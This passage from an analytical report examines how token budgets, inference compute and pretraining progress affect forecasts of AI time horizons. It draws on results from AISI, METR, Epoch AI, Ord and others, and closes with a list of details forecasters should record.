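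- **Local knowledge.** Epoch's staff know what their colleagues want from a chart or a project plan. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style and still produced a cluttered graph, so examples alone did not close this gap.

The feedback explanation also has trouble accounting for the human side of the comparison. Researchers get slow and unclear feedback on their choice of projects too, so Kahneman and Klein's argument should make us doubt their intuitions as well. Yet these tests use human judgement as the standard. A proposed test that METR's staff reject may be useless, or it may be useful in a way they don't appreciate. The first seems much more likely when they reject every design, but it would help to know how many proposals from human researchers they would accept without knowing who wrote them.

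A better experiment would use tasks matched for human completion time and for how common similar work is in the training data. Some models would train with quick feedback on their answers and others without it, and each would attempt the tasks with and without a checker, at several reasoning budgets. If feedback in training matters most, the models trained with quick feedback should choose better among their own drafts even without a checker. If the main problem is task length, both groups should do well on short judgement tasks and fail on long ones.

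## What returns to deliberation imply for forecasts of AI capability

Forecasters often predict AI progress by plotting the time horizons of successive models against their release dates and extending the line. Each point depends on how many tokens the testers let the model use. If a larger token budget helps newer models more than older ones, it raises the line and makes it steeper, which changes the forecast.

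### One set of models, two trend lines

AISI measured how the token budget affects time horizons on its hacking puzzles. The best models had an 80% time horizon of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. A token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and those runs count as failures, so the results with the smaller budget understated what the models could do. For about 8% of the puzzles, models succeeded only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens.

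The trend was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget for models released over the past year. If the horizon doubled every six months at the small budget, it would double every 3.75 months at the larger one. A forecaster using the small budget would then expect the horizon to grow 16-fold in two years, while one who studied the same models at the larger budget would expect it to grow 84-fold.

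AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the small budget. Dividing that by 1.6 would not give a very meaningful doubling time for the large budget, because the 4.7-month estimate is based on models going back to late 2024, while the 60% figure covers only the past year.

Some other choices of method affect the growth rate much less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's software tasks to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do them. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Forecasters therefore have some reason to trust the growth rate more than the horizon estimates, but probably only while the budget stays fixed.

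Tenfold increases in horizon also don't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human time increases. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A trend line fitted to models whose horizons were growing through the easier range could overestimate the speed of later progress.

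### The token cost of a longer horizon

AISI's two figures give a rough rate of return. If the horizon follows a power law in the budget, then

horizon = c × budget^a

a = ln(14 / 2) / ln(50 / 2.5) = ln 7 / ln 20 ≈ 0.65

A tenfold longer horizon then needs 10^(1/0.65) times the tokens, or about 35 times. Extending it from 14 hours to 140, about three and a half weeks of full-time work, would take the same models around 1.7 billion tokens per task.

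This estimate uses only two points, so it cannot show whether the curve bends. If most of the gain came between 2.5 and 10 million tokens, further gains would require far more tokens than the formula predicts, and the horizon might stop growing well before 140 hours. The exponent also differs between models. The model mentioned earlier, whose horizon rose from 40 minutes to four hours over the same range of token budgets, has an exponent of about 0.60. At that exponent, a tenfold longer horizon requires 47 times the tokens.

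### Dividing a year's progress between budget and model

Suppose the frontier horizon and the budget testers allow per task both grow tenfold over one year. With an exponent of 0.65, the larger budget accounts for a factor of 10^0.65, or about 4.5, and better models account for the remaining factor of about 2.2. A forecaster who thinks budgets will stop growing would then expect the horizon to grow 2.2-fold next year instead of tenfold.

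The calculation assumes that old and new models have the same exponent. If better models also get more from each extra token, the answer depends on which model the forecaster uses to measure the effect of the budget. Here is a case in which the old model has an exponent of 0.35 and the new one 0.65:

| 80% time horizon | 2.5 million tokens | 25 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | 2.2 hours |
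| New model | 2.2 hours | 10 hours |

Giving the old model the larger budget multiplies its horizon by 2.2, and then replacing it with the new model multiplies the horizon by another 4.5. If the model is replaced first, the new model accounts for the factor of 2.2 and the larger budget for the 4.5. Neither order is more correct. A factor of two in the total comes only from improving the model and the budget together, so it can't be credited to either one alone.

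AISI's results suggest that exponents have been rising. If the small-budget horizon doubled every six months, as in the earlier example, and the large-budget trend were 60% steeper, the gap between the two horizons would widen by a factor of 2.3 in a year. A sevenfold gap today would have been about threefold a year ago, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.37.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* suggests this happens because a better model's horizon keeps growing in proportion to spending up to longer tasks before it levels off, which fits the cost pattern described earlier. In the table, the old model could have passed the point where its returns fall off, while the new one could still be using most of its extra tokens to do longer jobs. If so, holding budgets at last year's level would hide most of what the new model can do,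 and raising them would have done little for the old one.

These causes are hard to separate in real data, as the arrival of reasoning models shows. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated around that time on three of the four measures it examined. But within a few months, developers had increased inference budgets, used more reinforcement learning (the reward-based training described earlier for DeepSeek's R1), and taught models to write out their reasoning. The measure that did not accelerate came from a test that allows only five attempts and no external tools, which fits the idea that larger budgets drove the acceleration. However, Epoch AI notes that recent training had not focused on that kind of task either.

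### Ord's argument that further gains will be expensive

Toby Ord worries that progress bought with inference has to be paid for again on every task. At its highest setting, o3 cost about $3,000 for a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. In his essay for Forethought, Ord also points out that running a model repeatedly and keeping its best answer gives a nearly straight line when performance is plotted against inference compute on a logarithmic axis. A straight line for a reasoning model therefore does not show that it is doing better than brute force, although Ord guessed that o1 was.

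Forecasts depend heavily on how fast costs fall. Ord assumed that the cost of a given result would fall about fourfold a year, so a thousandfold reduction would take five years. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad index of AI ability falls by a median of 73-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction takes about 19 months. The estimate is sensitive to method. Averaging the same data another way, and leaving out the score level that o1 distorts, gives 27-fold a year, which still puts a thousandfold reduction only about two years away.

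The price of the best AI results can rise from one year to the next even as the price of matching last year's results falls. If the cost of a fixed result falls 73-fold and a developer responds by using 100 times as much computation on the hardest tasks, those tasks still cost over a third more. Adoption depends on whether that cost rises faster than the value of the work, so the comparison with human wages described earlier is useful.

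In October 2025, Ord argued that further scaling of reinforcement learning would be expensive, so most further gains from computation would have to come from inference, which has recurring costs. OpenAI's charts for o1 showed scores on the AIME mathematics competition rising from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. Scaling up reinforcement learning was inexpensive at first because it made up a tiny part of the total training cost. Once it costs as much as the rest of training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5, from 2 units to 11.

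The evidence for the slopes comes mainly from a few charts on mathematics, and reinforcement learning may have become more efficient since then. The argument also relied on a stall in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. OpenAI's recent data, described below, suggest that the stall has ended.

One reply to Ord is that developers can amortise expensive reasoning by using it as training data, as in AlphaGo Zero. The developer pays for a long search once, and later users need less of it. Suppose a developer spends $1,000 on search for each of 10,000 good solutions, and a model trained on them can solve similar problems for $1 each. The developer has spent $10 million, and recovers it after about 10,000 further problems that would otherwise have cost $1,000 each.

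Ruiloba Portilla finds favourable conditions for this cycle but no direct evidence that developers are completing it. Inference is getting cheaper, and models have become smaller relative to the amount of text they train on, which makes long reasoning cheaper to generate. The cycle also depends on a good checker, so Ord's concern would remain stronger for work that is hard to check.

### Budgets larger than those used in training

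If a model can use only as much thinking per task as it was trained with, a developer has to pay for long reasoning runs during training before users can benefit from them. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that some recent models do not have this limit. He uses the term "compute extrapolation" for continued improvement at thinking budgets larger than those used per task in training.

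A single enormous training task would spoil this definition, because the model would have technically seen a large budget without learning much from it. Tillman therefore measures from N, chosen so that 99% of the training compute went to tasks that each used no more than N. He describes what happens beyond N with two numbers:

- The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. If a model keeps improving up to 20 times N and no further, its ceiling is 20.
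- The slope compares the gain beyond N with the gain that the earlier part of the curve would predict.

For a budget C above N, the slope p satisfies

performance at C = f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)]

where f is the curve fitted to budgets up to N. Suppose a model gained 10 points from each tenfold increase up to N. The curve predicts a further 20 points at 100 times N. If the model actually gains 12, its slope is 0.6. A slope of zero means no extrapolation, and a slope of one means that the model uses unfamiliar budgets as well as familiar ones.

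Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 had little or no compute extrapolation, and that developers began to master it only within the last year, perhaps only in some fields. He expects higher ceilings in mathematics and hacking, where a model can easily recognise partial progress, than in work where it cannot. This expectation agrees with the earlier budget experiments, in which models kept improving on hacking puzzles but soon levelled off on medical conversations.

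If more deliberation keeps raising the best performance a model can reach, the most impressive results would arrive earlier than training budgets suggest, because anyone with enough money could run a finished model for longer. Safety tests would also be harder to interpret, since a model that looks harmless at the tested deliberation budget may not be harmless at 100 times that budget.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this because developers do not publish N. If a model's performance keeps rising up to 50 million tokens, the model might be extrapolating, or the developer might have trained it on tasks of that size. Tillman's definition also requires the same method on both sides of N. Picking the best of ten runs with a test suite can beat a single run even if the model can't make use of a longer run, so an evaluator who counts the best of several runs could mistake the test suite's effect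 for compute extrapolation.

### Exchanging training for inference

Ruiloba Portilla also estimates how much inference can replace training. He did the analysis during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Such a ban would achieve less if developers could make up for smaller training runs by letting models think longer.

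He estimates that a model with a tenth of the training compute would need about 10^1.4, or 25, times as much inference compute to do as well. In his worked example, the factor is smaller, about 14 (10^1.16). To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with ten times as many operations needed 111,300. The factor of 14 is close to the 15 that Jones found in Hex, although the agreement may be a coincidence.

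The ratio is in tokens, and a larger model uses more computation per token. If the model with ten times the training had about three times as many parameters and used proportionally more computation per token, the smaller model would need only about 4.5 times the computation to generate 14 times the tokens. The models in each group also differ in much more than training compute. Those with more training are often newer and use better methods, so the comparison may exaggerate how much the training itself contributes.

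Whether it saves money to train a smaller model and spend more on inference depends on how much people use the model. Suppose a small model costs $100 million to train and a large one costs $1 billion. The large model does a task with 10 cents of inference, and the small one needs 25 times as much, or $2.50. The large model saves $2.40 per task, so it recovers its extra $900 million in training costs after 375 million tasks. A company with many millions of users would do better with the large model, while a laboratory with a few thousand important problems would do better running the small one for longer.

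There is also a limit to how much training extra inference can replace. At Ruiloba Portilla's rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would need about 16,000 times as much inference to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. In his data, scores level off long before such an increase could close the gap, and models with more training do better at every inference budget. But the number of tokens a model can use before its scores level off has mostly grown over time, so the limit may rise.

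The exchange rate also varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b, which used nine times as much training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as many points per extra token. On tau2-bench, where agents deal with customers, the smaller model gained more. A single exchange rate for all of AI would therefore be misleading, even if it is about right on average.

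### If computing power grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, ask what would happen if developers could not keep expanding their supply of computing power so fast. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which need computing power too. This gives

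growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experimental compute)

where γ is the percentage gain in horizon from 1% more effective training compute, and r is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more experimental compute. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, the horizon grows half as fast. A doubling time of seven months, the long-run figure they use, would become 14.

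Under OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported in 2025, growth continues at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. In the forecast based on these projections, AI reaches a 50% horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay is longer at 80% reliability, seven years, because models are further from that standard today and more of the remaining progress falls in the period of slower growth.

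The most questionable assumption is that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, which Whitfill and colleagues adopt partly to keep the model simple. This rules out AI systems doing enough research to speed up progress without more computing power. They also sketch a version in which research labour matters. If AI adds research labour fast enough to offset slower growth in computing power, the delay could shrink or disappear.

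In a test of part of the model on two families of open models, the logarithm of the horizon rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of training compute, with some flattening at the top. This result supports the link between compute and horizon within a family, but it cannot show whether algorithms would improve more slowly with fewer experiments.

The forecast leaves out inference, so it could overstate the delay. Suppose the doubling time goes from seven months to 14. After 28 months, the horizon has grown fourfold instead of 16-fold. With AISI's exponent of 0.65, users could make up this fourfold shortfall with about eight times the tokens per task. After another 28 months, the shortfall is 16-fold, and making it up would take about 70 times the tokens. Larger token budgets could offset a short slowdown much more easily than a long one. A shortage of chips would make this harder, because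 it would restrict inference as well as training.

### Faster progress in recognition

In November 2026, OpenAI published data on something close to recognition in its models. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should track how well a model predicts text after pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. The measure is

log-perplexity = −(average of log p)

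where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. With natural logarithms, these correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. OpenAI also reports that writing out a chain of reasoning does not improve the score, so the measure largely leaves out the benefits of deliberation.

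Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) analysed 13 models for METR. Their log-perplexity on OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being nearly three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years must have come from post-training and reasoning. In this report's terms, the models got much better at search, while their recognition barely improved, as far as this measure captures it.

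If recognition now improves faster, the theory described earlier predicts larger returns to search on hard tasks and smaller returns on easy ones. For example, suppose better pretraining raises the chance of solving a hard problem from 0.1% to 1% per attempt. With 100 attempts and a perfect checker, the success rate would rise from about 10% to 63%.

Broad measures of capability have not yet accelerated as well, although one would expect them to, especially those that let models use many tokens. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, describes a METR research note on this discrepancy. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and that progress in this ability can raise benchmark results while log-perplexity hardly changes. Overall progress could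 then have stayed steady while its source changed, with better use of tokens contributing most before 2026 and better pretraining contributing more since.

That explanation is a hypothesis, but Anthropic's experience gives it some support. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's pretraining curve. Techkoll reports Kaplan's observation that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability but barely changed this measure. Anthropic's curve also seems to have steepened in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's.

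The faster pretraining progress may not last. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research all at once. On that view, the steep line mostly reflects catching up. The measurement may also be faulty. *Don't Worry About the Vase* reports that Ord suspects a fault and that OpenAI admits its test set is small, though the blog doubts that this explains the result.

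OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. If progress continued at the recent rate, a model at 0.70 would follow one at 0.76 in about five months, compared with nearly three years at the old rate.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running collection of posts, includes a recent argument that AI progress roughly doubled in speed once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025. Both speed-ups may have come from large-scale training in reasoning, which Anthropic would have adopted later. If so, they are poor evidence that progress keeps accelerating. A forecaster who looked only at the best model from any company could mistake a change of leader for a second acceleration across the field.

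### Benchmark horizons and work inside companies

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He used data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. For the same models, the 80% horizons he derived from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. When he instead used the best model available on 1 September, the benchmark horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes. He also found that the internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

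Part of the gap probably comes from how the work is graded. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can grade, and passing the grader is often easier than satisfying a colleague. An entry in METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests on a popular benchmark.

Naam discusses several objections, including that Epoch AI's capability index, which he used for the conversion, may not be the right measure, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in his data. Another is that some internal tasks may have been impossible, for example because the agent lacked access to a file. This could matter more than it seems, because an 80% horizon leaves little room for failures unrelated to task length.

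Suppose a model's 50% horizon is five times as long as its 80% horizon, and its odds of success fall as a power of task length. Making a task five times as long then divides the odds by four, from 4 to 1 (80%) to even (50%). If 15% of the tasks are impossible, the model has to solve 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which means odds of 16 to 1. Those odds are four times as high, so the measured 80% horizon would be a fifth as long. If more than 20% were impossible, the model would have no 80% horizon.

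Smaller token budgets could widen the gap further. If employees gave their agents a twentieth of the tokens that a benchmark allows, AISI's figures would suggest a horizon about a seventh as long. Combined with the effect of the impossible tasks, that would make the gap a factor of 35. These inputs are invented, so the closeness to Naam's 33 is not meaningful. But a gap of this size could arise even if the benchmark results were right, and it could shrink quickly if companies set tasks up better and allowed longer runs.

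Naam's comparison is still a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to AI. The slower growth he found is harder to explain with a fixed share of impossible tasks, although a few months of data from one company cannot settle the question. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

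### What a forecaster should record

A time horizon or benchmark score is much more useful for forecasting if it comes with a few details about how the testers obtained it:

- The budget per task, in both tokens and money. It should be clear whether the token limit includes text that the model reads as well as text it writes.
- The checker. A forecaster needs to know what decided that an attempt had succeeded, and whether the model could see the verdict and try again. A horizon based on hidden tests and one based on a manager's approval measure different things.
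- Serial or parallel use. If the testers counted a task as solved when any of ten runs solved it, users will get the same result only if they can tell which run that was.
- The cost per success, including the cost of failed attempts and of checking.
- Whether the curve was still rising at the largest budget. AISI is trying to define minimum informative budgets by checking when extra compute stops bringing harder tasks within a model's reach, and is working on ways to predict expensive runs from cheaper ones.

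Two similar time-horizon figures can support different predictions, depending on whether performance was still rising at the largest token budget tested. If a model's measured horizon reached 14 hours and was still rising at 50 million tokens, 14 hours is a lower bound, and a larger budget alone may produce the next jump. If the curve had been flat since 10 million tokens, a longer horizon would probably require a better model, a better checker or a better way of using the tokens.
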